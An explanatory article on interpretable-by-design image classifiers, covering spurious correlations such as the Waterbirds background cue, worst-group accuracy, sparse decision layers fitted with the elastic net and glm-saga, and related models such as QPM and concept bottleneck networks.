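# Debuggable-by-design neural networks: simplifying deep models to find learned biases and spurious correlations

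## Spurious correlations and what makes a network debuggable

A neural network classifier uses millions of numerical weights to assign a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or "toxic" to a comment. Training sets those weights to reduce the error on labelled examples, but it does not constrain how the network arrives at the right label. A network can therefore score well by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as a lake behind a bird or the name of a religious group in an abusive comment. Builders of debuggable-by-design networks restrict the structure, usually by removing most of the connections at some point in the network, so that a person can inspect the few quantities behind a prediction and notice when one of them represents such a cue.

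Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, start from a simple division of the network into a feature extractor and a decision layer. The feature extractor is everything up to the last layer. It turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, the deep features $f_1(x), \dots, f_d(x)$, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. The decision layer then gives every class $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the deep features plus a constant called the intercept:

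$$s_c(x) = w_{c1} f_1(x) + w_{c2} f_2(x) + \dots + w_{cd} f_d(x) + b_c$$

The network outputs the class with the highest score. In a dense decision layer, nearly all the weights $w$ are non-zero. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 deep features, so a dense layer for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection has about two million weights, too many for a person to read. A sparse decision layer gives non-zero weights to only a few features per class. Wong and colleagues used the elastic net, a penalised form of linear regression, to reduce the number of features to 20 or 30 per class on ImageNet.

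*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) defines a spurious correlation as a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the label's meaning. For example, most ImageNet pictures of butterflies also contain flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the fish. The paper's most worrying example is a set of pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray scans. Spurious correlations are in the data, whereas bias, in the sense that matters for debugging, is a model's systematic reliance on a spurious or unwanted cue. A model trained on data with a spurious correlation may not learn to rely on it.

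Whether a cue is spurious is partly a matter of judgement. Wong and colleagues asked annotators whether a pattern belonged to the object or to its surroundings, and counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious, because people can check this easily. This rule works for cues such as lakes and fishermen, but it does not cover a hair-colour classifier that relies on the gender of the person in the picture, because gender is not part of the surroundings.

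### The Waterbirds dataset and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with a known spurious correlation to study the fault under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of existing photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a background of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

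Their paper reports 4,795 training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, lists all four groups, and its counts add up to the same total. Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers but assign them to the wrong groups, listing 184 waterbirds on land instead of 56. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of an imaginary classifier that ignores the bird and labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird".

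| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

This classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, an average accuracy of 95.0%, without any information about birds. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue, is 0%.

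Average accuracy depends heavily on which test images are included. The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each kind of background, so the background-only classifier would score 50% on a plain average, revealing its reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the figure back to 95.0%. Their weighting reproduces the usual situation, in which a developer holds out part of the collected data for testing, so the test images have the same correlation as the training images.

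Real networks behave much like the imaginary one. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way labelled every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but only 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, slightly below what a classifier using only the background would get, and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The two networks differed by 3.5 points in average accuracy and by more than 53 points in worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the weighted average, so a fall from 100% to 60% in that group lowers the average by less than half a point.

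The same paper also found a gap between average and worst-group accuracy in datasets whose examples were not artificially combined. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few men are blond, a hair-colour classifier was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% on its worst group. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction in the training data. A language model was 82.5% accurate on this task on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

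### Why training settles on the cue

A network trained on Waterbirds can rely on the background even though the bird is in plain view in every image. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on memorisation. A network with enough weights can fit every training image by memorising details of the individual images that its general rule gets wrong. If it uses the background, it has to memorise only the 240 images in which bird and background disagree, whereas if it uses the bird, it has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to classify. When the bird is a noisier signal than the background, using the background takes less memorisation, so training tends towards it.

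They tested the idea on 3,000 simulated data points, where larger models did better on average but worse on the worst group. The harm from model size disappeared when they either replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. Their explanation assumes that the spurious feature is the cleaner of the two signals, which they acknowledge may not hold in real data.

Training for average accuracy does not discourage use of the cue either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss, so using the cue can improve performance as long as the test data resemble the training data.

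A network that relies on the background may still have good features for the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the normal test images and on copies showing the same kinds of bird against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal images (higher than the 60.0% above, since the two teams trained differently) and 93.7% on grey. When they removed every exception from the training set, so that background and label agreed perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on grey. Both networks had learned useful features for the bird, but their decision layers gave the background too much weight.

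An invented example makes the mechanism concrete. Suppose a network has two deep features, one equal to 1 when the picture shows a seabird's bill and the other equal to 1 when it shows water, and suppose the decision layer answers "waterbird" whenever

$$1 \times \text{bill} + 3 \times \text{water} - 2 > 0.$$

A gull on the sea scores 2 and a wren in a forest scores −2, and both are classified correctly. A gull in a forest scores −1 and is misclassified as a landbird, and a wren by a lake scores 1 and is misclassified as a waterbird. Swapping the two weights, so that the bill counts 3 and the water 1, makes all four answers right without changing the feature extractor. The decision layer is therefore a promising place to look for a bias and to repair one, and Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by refitting that layer alone. But when artificial images paired a very simple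 cue with a much more complex object, and the cue predicted the label perfectly, they could not recover the object well from the network's features.

Some newer networks also have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained on images paired with text, remain vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds.

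### One fault under several names

Research on spurious correlations is published under several names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that research communities pursue the same goal under different terms and mostly cite their own members. "Shortcut learning" means that a network uses an easy cue in place of a valid strategy. "Simplicity bias" is a suspected cause, the tendency of training to fit simple features first. Researchers who build explanation methods usually use the term "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Researchers in "group robustness" or "distributionally robust optimization" describe the fault by its measurable result, low accuracy in some group.

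The terms a paper uses often indicate what its method needs. For example, work on group robustness tends to assume that at least part of the data has group labels, which Delzer and Bender point out are rarely available in practice.

### Explaining a finished model and restructuring it

That requirement is the main weakness of worst-group accuracy as a way of finding bias, because the measure can only test for a cue that somebody has already thought of and labelled. A low score can also have more than one cause. A classifier that answered "landbird" to every Waterbirds image would score 76.8% on average and 0% on its worst group, the same worst-group score as the background-only classifier, without using the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly argues that in accuracy-based tests of CLIP, confusion between similar classes can be mistaken for reliance on the background. Finding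 a cue that nobody has listed requires a way to examine what the network computes.

The more common approach is to leave the trained network as it is and explain its outputs afterwards. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to its influence on one prediction. Local surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, make many altered copies of one input with parts hidden or words deleted, record the network's output for each copy, and fit a small, readable model to the results. Such methods have found real faults. Delzer and Bender describe one classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

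Wong and colleagues object that explanations of this kind cover one example or one neuron at a time, and they cite studies in which local explanations were misleading about the model as a whole. Even if a hundred saliency maps all highlight the bird, the network's next prediction may depend on the background. A surrogate is a second model that approximates the network near one input and may fit it badly elsewhere.

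The alternative is to change the network so that there is less to explain. With a sparse decision layer, the score for a class is a sum of twenty or thirty terms that anyone can list, with no approximation and the same weights for every input. Wong and colleagues write that the features the layer uses "entirely determine the model's behavior", which is true only of the last step. Each deep feature is itself the output of a long computation that remains as opaque as before. To work out what a feature responds to, Wong and colleagues go back to LIME and to synthetic images that maximize the feature. After-the-fact methods are therefore still needed, though for a smaller task, and a person who misnames a feature will still misread the model. User studies have to test whether people can interpret such features.

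Other designs restrict the network elsewhere. A concept bottleneck model predicts the label using only scores for concepts that people have named, and a prototype network uses only how closely parts of the image resemble learned example patches. A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained with nearly all the weights in every layer fixed at zero. Unlike explaining a finished model, all of these designs produce a different network, which may be less accurate than the dense original and may have biases that the original lacks.

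Wong and colleagues aim for tools that help designers "uncover unexpected model behaviors", which they call a more actionable, intermediate goal than the usual one of characterising the model's whole decision process. This goal is easier to meet, because a designer who spots one wrong feature has gained something even if the rest of the network stays obscure. It also means that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is sound.

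A developer first simplifies the network, or trains a simple one from the start, and measures the loss in accuracy. The developer then inspects the features the network uses. If the developer suspects that a feature relies on a spurious cue, the next step is to change that cue in some inputs and check whether the predictions change. If they do, the developer can repair the network by deleting the feature, refitting the decision layer or retraining on different data. The developer then has to test for the bias again, because a repair can leave it in place or even reverse it.

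## Fitting a sparse final layer to a trained network

To build a sparse decision layer with Wong and colleagues' method, the developer freezes the feature extractor, runs every training example through it once and records the deep features. For a ResNet-50, this produces a table with one row per image and 2,048 columns. The developer then rescales each column to mean zero and variance one, and fits a linear classifier that predicts each image's label from its row. The fit penalises large weights, so without rescaling, a feature with small values would need a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty could remove it just because of its units.

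Wong and colleagues used the elastic net to make the decision layer sparse. They chose it because statisticians have studied sparse linear models for decades and have methods, including this one, with proven guarantees of optimality. The alternative was pruning, which engineers usually use to compress a network and which deletes the weights that seem to matter least.

### The elastic net

The elastic net is easiest to write down for linear regression. Let $x_i$ be the list of features for training example $i$, $y_i$ its target value and $N$ the number of examples. The fit finds the weights $\beta$ and the intercept $\beta_0$ that solve

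$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^\top\beta+\beta_0-y_i\right)^2+\lambda R_\alpha(\beta), \qquad R_\alpha(\beta)=\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2+\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

The first part measures the prediction error and the second is the penalty. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two terms. The method is the LASSO when $\alpha=1$, which leaves only the absolute term, and ridge regression when $\alpha=0$, which leaves only the squared term. For classification, each class has its own weights, and the cross-entropy loss replaces the squared error. This loss is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability.

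The absolute-value term sets some weights to exactly zero. Changing a weight from 0 to a small value $\delta$ adds $\lambda\alpha\delta$ to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero unless the change reduces the error by more than that. The squared term adds only $\lambda(1-\alpha)\delta^2/2$, which is negligible when $\delta$ is small, so on its own it shrinks large weights but rarely makes one exactly zero.

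The squared term makes the solution unique and determines how weight is divided among overlapping features. Suppose two features are identical and the best prediction gives them a combined weight of 1. The absolute term is the same whether one feature has all the weight or each has half. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the elastic net divides the weight equally. *A Generalized Spiking Locally Competitive Algorithm for Multiple Optimization Problems* (2024) describes a similar difference for correlated features in general, with the LASSO keeping one feature from the group and discarding the others, while the elastic net keeps them and adjusts their weights.

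This grouping helps with debugging. If three features all respond to water, a LASSO fit may select only one of them, and if the developer deletes it, the next fit can select another. An elastic net fit is more likely to select all three at once. The effect depends on $\alpha$, which Wong and colleagues set to 0.99 in their timing experiments, leaving the squared term very little influence. At that setting, exact duplicates still share their weight equally, but similar features can get quite different weights.

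### The regularisation path

Nobody knows in advance which value of $\lambda$ gives a layer that is both readable and accurate, so Wong and colleagues fit the classifier for a whole series of values. The series is called the regularisation path, and it starts from the smallest penalty that leaves every weight at zero and only the intercept in use:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\max_j |r_j|}{\alpha}.$$

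Here $r_j$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and the target, both standardised, so the feature most correlated with the target determines the starting point. From there the solver works through 100 values of $\lambda$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, down to $0.001\,\lambda_{\max}$ ($0.0001\,\lambda_{\max}$ in the timing runs). Each value is about 7% smaller than the one before. Neighbouring values have similar solutions, so each fit starts from the previous fit's weights and needs to change them only slightly.

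The path yields 100 classifiers, from one that uses no features to one that uses most or all of them. Wong and colleagues hold out a tenth of the training data, and the developer picks a classifier by its accuracy on that tenth.

The path also ranks the features by when their weights become non-zero. A feature that enters early tends to improve accuracy more than one that enters late. For example, this ranking could reveal a spurious correlation in the Waterbirds training set. A network might have one feature that detects a water background without error, and another that detects waterbirds but is wrong about one bird in ten. Based on the group counts, the water feature would have a correlation of 0.87 with the label "waterbird" and the bird feature 0.75, so the water feature would enter a linear regression first. If the bird feature's errors are unrelated to the background, that feature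 would enter only after the penalty has fallen by about 40%.

A developer who reads the path from the start would see the water feature right away. In Wong and colleagues' plots for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places-10, a set of ten scene types, early features look more closely related to the object than later ones. This impression comes from a few classes and cannot hold for every dataset, since the order reflects only how well a feature predicts the training labels. An early feature that has nothing to do with the object deserves attention first. A late position is weaker evidence, since a feature may enter late only because a similar one is already in the model.

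Wong and colleagues suggest that the order may also indicate which features matter in the original network. This inference is indirect because the original dense layer receives the same features as the sparse layer but was fit separately and may weight them differently.

### How glm-saga fits the layer

The elastic net dates from 2005, but existing solvers could not handle a million images and thousands of features. The standard solver, the R package glmnet, uses coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and is hard to run in parallel. The optimisers in deep-learning libraries run in parallel but handle the absolute penalty badly because it has a kink at zero. To converge, they have to lower the learning rate gradually. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fitting a single value of $\lambda$ this way took about four hours on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training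 photographs in ten classes.

Their own solver, glm-saga, builds on an algorithm called SAGA. An ordinary stochastic method estimates the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, and the noise persists even when the weights are nearly right. SAGA reduces it by keeping a table with the most recent gradient for every training example. One iteration of glm-saga runs as follows:

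1. Draw a batch of examples (512 in the timing experiments) and compute their average gradient $g$.
2. Look up the stored gradients of the same examples, whose average is $g'$, and form the corrected gradient $g-g'+\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average over the whole table.
3. Move the weights against the corrected gradient, by a fixed step size $\gamma$.
4. Apply the proximal step, which accounts for the penalty.
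5. Replace the stored gradients of these examples with the new ones and update $\bar g$.

As the weights settle, $g$ and $g'$ become nearly equal, so the noise from the choice of batch cancels out. The solver can then converge without lowering the step size.

The proximal step acts on each weight separately, with two thresholds, $\lambda_1=\gamma\lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda_2=\gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$:

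$$\text{new weight}=\operatorname{sign}(\beta)\,\frac{\max(|\beta|-\lambda_1,\;0)}{1+\lambda_2}.$$

The step moves the weight towards zero by $\lambda_1$, stopping if it reaches zero, and then divides the result by $1+\lambda_2$. (The paper writes this as three cases and omits a minus sign in the condition for negative weights.) With $\lambda_1=0.05$ and $\lambda_2=0.02$, a weight of 0.30 becomes $(0.30-0.05)/1.02=0.245$, and a weight of −0.30 becomes −0.245. A weight of 0.04 is smaller than $\lambda_1$, so it becomes exactly 0 and stays there until a later gradient step moves it beyond 0.05 in either direction. The intercept has no penalty, so it skips this step.

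Storing a full gradient for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images would take about 10.5 terabytes at four bytes per number, which is normally too much to store in practice. Each gradient has 1,000 × 2,048 entries, one for each pairing of a class with a feature. But in a linear model, the gradient for one example and one class is the example's feature vector multiplied by a single number, the prediction error $a_i=x_i^\top\beta+\beta_0-y_i$. The features are already available, so the solver needs to store only this error for each example and class. This shrinks the table by a factor of 2,048, to about 5.1 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a graphics card.

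Because of this saving, the solver loses its guaranteed convergence rate. The gradient of the squared penalty is a multiple of the weights, while the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the example's features, so one number per class cannot represent both. Wong and colleagues therefore handle both the squared and absolute penalties in the proximal step. The rest of the objective may then lack strong convexity, a minimum amount of curvature that the published convergence proof for minibatch SAGA requires. They acknowledge that the proof "no longer strictly applies" but report that the solver still converges well in practice. The solution is still unique because the squared penalty remains in the objective.

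With no guarantee to rely on, the solver stops when the weights change by less than 0.0001 in a step. On ImageNet, where progress varies more from batch to batch, it stops when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 over five passes through the data. The number of non-zero weights matters more for debugging than tiny changes in their values, and Wong and colleagues say that on most problems this number has stopped changing by the time the first rule ends the run.

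One experiment compared the running times of glm-saga and glmnet on CIFAR-10, using deep features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each run computed a full path of 100 fits.

| Training examples | glmnet (minutes) | glm-saga (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga on a graphics card, so the comparison reflects differences in hardware as well as algorithm. The growth in running time is more informative than the ratio in any one row. Between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, glmnet's time rose 29-fold and glm-saga's less than 2.5-fold. glm-saga computed the full ImageNet path in about six hours on one graphics card, which makes the method practical for anyone who can store the features.

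### Searching for the best layer of a given size

A developer who can read only twenty features would ideally want the most accurate layer that uses at most twenty. There are more than $10^{47}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 2,048, which is too many to try them all. The elastic net solves an easier problem that only approximates this one. Its solutions are sparse, but its penalty shrinks even the weights it keeps.

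Newer solvers tackle the exact problem with branch and bound, which discards groups of combinations after proving that none can beat the best model found so far. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) speeds up the proofs (GLMs are generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression). On problems with 8,000 or more features, using a graphics card cut the running time by a further factor of about ten.

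*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) presents a method that processes many branches at once and can also collect the Rashomon set, meaning all the sparse models whose performance is close to the best. This set could help with debugging because, if two layers predict equally well and only one uses the background, the developer can choose the other. By contrast, the elastic net returns only one layer for each value of $\lambda$.

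### Decision trees on deep features

Even a good solver changes only the final layer. The features come from a network that could spread one pattern over hundreds of them, because its original dense layer could combine them all. A sparse layer can only select from these features as they are. Some researchers have therefore trained the network itself to suit a simpler final step.

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces the final linear layer with a decision tree. The resulting neural-backed decision tree makes a sequence of choices, for instance between animals and vehicles and then between kinds of animal, and the path it takes explains its prediction. The choices are differentiable, so an additional loss for the tree can train the whole network. Wan and colleagues say that this forces the network to learn high-level concepts, and they report that their trees are at least as accurate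 as ordinary networks on CIFAR and ImageNet.

Wong and colleagues object that fitting and labelling the tree relies on heuristics and needs an existing hierarchy for the subject, such as WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Few specialised tasks have one. Debugging is also difficult because a label such as "animal" describes the classes below a branch rather than the evidence for choosing it. If the network separates waterbirds from landbirds by the background, the branch between them still looks sensible. A short path through the tree also does not limit the number of deep features behind each choice.

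### Classifiers with five features per class

A group at Leibniz University Hannover has kept the linear layer and made it much smaller. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) argue that a class should depend on about five features, based on psychological research on how many items people can consider at once. Limiting the features per class is not enough, because different classes can use different features and someone has to work out what each one detects. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that a glm-saga layer with at most five features per class on average still used 809 features in total on CUB-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

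The SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision") in *Take 5* uses only 50 features for the whole dataset. Norrenbrock and colleagues first train a dense network with an extra loss term that is lower when the features most important to a prediction respond to different parts of the image. They then select the 50 features one at a time, using a version of glm-saga that groups each feature's weights across all classes. Its proximal step sets the whole group to zero if its overall size is below the threshold, and otherwise shrinks it. Whenever a new feature enters the model, they add it to the selection and restart the solver. Finally, they run the ordinary glm-saga path on the 50 selected features and take a solution that averages five features per class.

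In the last stage, Norrenbrock and colleagues fix the sparse layer and continue training the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them. This is their largest departure from Wong and colleagues, who never alter the features. It recovers much of the accuracy lost to such extreme sparsity. On ImageNet, the SLDD-Model reaches 72.7%, compared with 58.0% for a glm-saga layer with five features per class on a frozen network. The disadvantage for debugging is that the features are no longer those of the original model.

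With five features per bird species and 50 in total, an average feature serves 20 species. This sharing should keep a feature from becoming a detector for a single class, which would explain nothing. But a feature with a real-valued weight can still favour one class strongly. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) address this in *Q-SENN* by rounding the weights. They start from the end of the glm-saga path, where the penalty is weakest, and keep only the largest weights, an average of five per class. They then replace each with $+r$ or $-r$, where $r$ is the average size of the weights they kept, so a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. They fine-tune the network to the rounded layer, fit a new layer to the changed features and repeat the cycle several times.

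The Q-SENN paper argues that repeating the cycle of fitting and fine-tuning removes spurious links between features and classes. A feature that has to serve many classes becomes more general during fine-tuning, so an assignment that relied on a coincidence stops being useful and the next fit drops it. The paper tests this on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-2011 in which each species has a characteristic background in the training images but not in the test images. A dense ResNet-50 was 39.4% accurate, the frozen network with a five-feature glm-saga layer 36.0%, the SLDD-Model 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Making the final layer sparse therefore did not by itself reduce reliance on the background. Most of the improvement was already present in the SLDD-Model, which has no repeated cycle, so repetition can account for only a small part of it.

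QPM, the quadratic programming enhanced model, no longer uses glm-saga at all. Norrenbrock and colleagues choose the features and assign them to classes in a single optimisation. Let $s_d$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $d$ and 0 if not, and let $w_{cd}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses feature $d$. They maximise

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{d}a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d\;-\;s^\top R\,s\;+\;b^\top s,$$

where $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between feature $d$ and class $c$ in the training data. The matrix $R$ records how similar the features are to one another, so the second term discourages duplicates. The vector $b$ expresses a preference for particular features, by default those that respond to a small area of the image. The constraints require 50 features in total, exactly five for every class, and no two classes with the same five. A standard solver needs about four hours for the bird data and 11 for ImageNet, and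 fine-tuning follows as before. The score of a class is then the plain sum of its five features, with no weights and no intercept.

| Method | Features in total, CUB-2011 | Features per class | Weights | Feature extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glm-saga, limited to five per class | 809 | at most 5 on average | any value | frozen |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 on average | any value | fine-tuned once |
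| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 on average | $-r$, 0 or $r$ | fine-tuned repeatedly |
| QPM | 50 | exactly 5 | 0 or 1 | fine-tuned once |

Norrenbrock and colleagues criticise glm-saga as a local method that selects features suboptimally. The criticism fits the way the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN use it, adding one feature at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. It does not apply to the elastic net itself, which is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. QPM's selection is optimal only in the sense that it maximises correlation with the training labels, so a water feature with a correlation of 0.87 would be an excellent candidate. A developer could set a low value in the vector $b$ to keep a suspect feature out of the selection, but fine-tuning might then teach another feature the same cue.

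Equal weights make classes easy to compare. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in a feature that responds to the head, and the network mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that did not show the head. A reader of the two feature lists could have predicted this error. Pairs that differ in a single feature are rare in QPM, so *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that makes many of the most similar classes share all but one of their features. It also sets negative feature values to zero, so that only positive evidence contributes to a class score. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the QPM procedure to a visual foundation model, a large image network trained for general use.

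### One feature, several meanings

All these models make the step from features to classes easy to read, but a single feature can still respond to unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. For each feature of a finished QPM, they took the correctly classified training images of the classes that use it and recorded which units were active in the earlier layers. They then reduced each record to a single number and used a statistical criterion to decide how many clusters the numbers formed. A feature with only one meaning should produce one cluster.

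On ResNet-50 networks, they found an average of more than two clusters per feature in every configuration they tried. As a check, they trained QPMs on a mixture of bird and car photographs, which should have no concept in common except colour. Many features were used for both bird species and car models, and the clusters separated the bird images from the car images perfectly, although the method had no information about which dataset an image came from.

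A cluster is a pattern in the network's activity and need not match anything a person would name. Still, the result suggests that using few features makes each one harder to interpret. With 50 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each feature is used for 100 classes on average, and Norrenbrock and colleagues concede that no person could name a single concept equally important to all of them. They found an average of 4.93 clusters per feature, or nearly 250 in total. A developer who looked at a few images and labelled such a feature "water" might be describing only one of about five patterns it detects.

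## Building a classifier around named concepts or image patches

If a feature detects five patterns, nobody can give it one accurate name after training. Concept bottleneck models avoid this by fixing the names before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks with a layer that has one unit for each concept on a list, such as "bone spurs" for knee X-rays or a wing colour for birds. The network then predicts the label from those concept scores alone. A prototype network gives each unit a picture instead of a name, usually a patch of a training photograph. Both designs give a developer looking for bias a layer that is meant to be readable, but it is readable only if each unit detects what its name or picture suggests.

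### Concept bottleneck models

The network has two parts. The first, $g$, turns the image $x$ into concept scores $\hat c=g(x)$, and the second, $h$, turns the scores into a prediction $\hat y=h(\hat c)$. To train $g$, the developer needs concept labels for the training examples as well as the usual label. Koh and colleagues had concept labels for two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was to identify the 200 bird species in CUB-2011, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority answer for its species on each attribute.

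They compared three ways of training. In an independent bottleneck, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images and $h$ learns to predict labels from the true concepts, so neither part affects the other. A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ first and then fits $h$ to the scores that $g$ produces. A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once by minimising

$$L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}},$$

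where $\lambda$ sets the importance of getting the concepts right. In joint training, mistakes on the label also change $g$, so a concept score can drift away from its name if that improves the classification.

A user can overwrite a concept score and see how the prediction changes, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. In the X-ray task, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. This kind of intervention tests how $h$ uses a concept, but not whether $g$ based its "bone spurs" score on the bone or on something else in the scan. To test that, the user has to edit the image so that the concept appears or disappears. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, lists this as a separate kind of intervention.

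Koh and colleagues also created TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-2011 whose backgrounds change between training and testing. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. Their explanation is that many species share a wing colour, but each species has its own background in the training images, so the background is a poor guide to wing colour. The bottleneck models' concept error still rose from about 3% on the ordinary bird photographs to about 7% on TravelingBirds. Pasting birds onto new scenes may account for some of this rise, but the rise also suggests that the concept scores depended partly on the background. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that held-out data with the same correlation could hide this problem.

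### Concept scores without concept labels

Few datasets have concept labels for every image. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore start from a finished network and look for each concept in its deep features. They collect 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, which can come from a different dataset, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector $v_i$ perpendicular to the boundary represents concept $i$, and an image with deep features $f(x)$ gets the score

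$$\frac{f(x)\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

If the network is CLIP, the concept vectors don't require example images. CLIP encodes text and images in the same space, so the encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes. A linear layer, trained with an elastic net penalty, then predicts the class from the concept scores.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the use of text to networks other than CLIP. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They deleted concepts that were too long, too similar to a class name or another concept, or hardly present in the training images, as measured by CLIP.

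CLIP then scored every training image for every remaining concept. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a new linear layer on the original network's deep features so that each unit's activations across the training images matched CLIP's scores for one concept. To measure similarity, they standardised and then cubed both sets of values, which gives most influence to the images where the concept is strongest. They dropped any concept whose unit matched CLIP poorly on validation images and fitted the final layer with glm-saga, leaving 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, and 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights in its final layer are non-zero.

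Suppose such a model receives a photograph of a duck in a forest, and its backbone produces three deep features with values 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 (all numbers here are invented). The unit for "webbed feet" has weights 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2, so its raw score is $0.2+1.8-0.2=1.8$. If this unit averages 0.6 on the training images with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standardised score is $(1.8-0.6)/0.8=1.5$. The other concepts are scored in the same way, and the final layer multiplies each score by a weight to make the prediction.

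| Concept (invented example) | Standardised score | Weight for "waterbird" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| webbed feet | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| a flat bill | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| a lake | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.08 |
| trees | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.70 |
| feathers | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.88. Adding the intercept of −0.30 gives −1.18, and a negative total means the model predicts "landbird". Oikarinen and colleagues show users a bar chart of the largest contributions and put "NOT" in front of concepts with negative scores, so the longest bar here would be labeled "NOT a lake". Setting the scores for "a lake" and "trees" to zero, their training average, raises the total to 0.60, so the concepts describing the bird are enough on their own to change the prediction to "waterbird".

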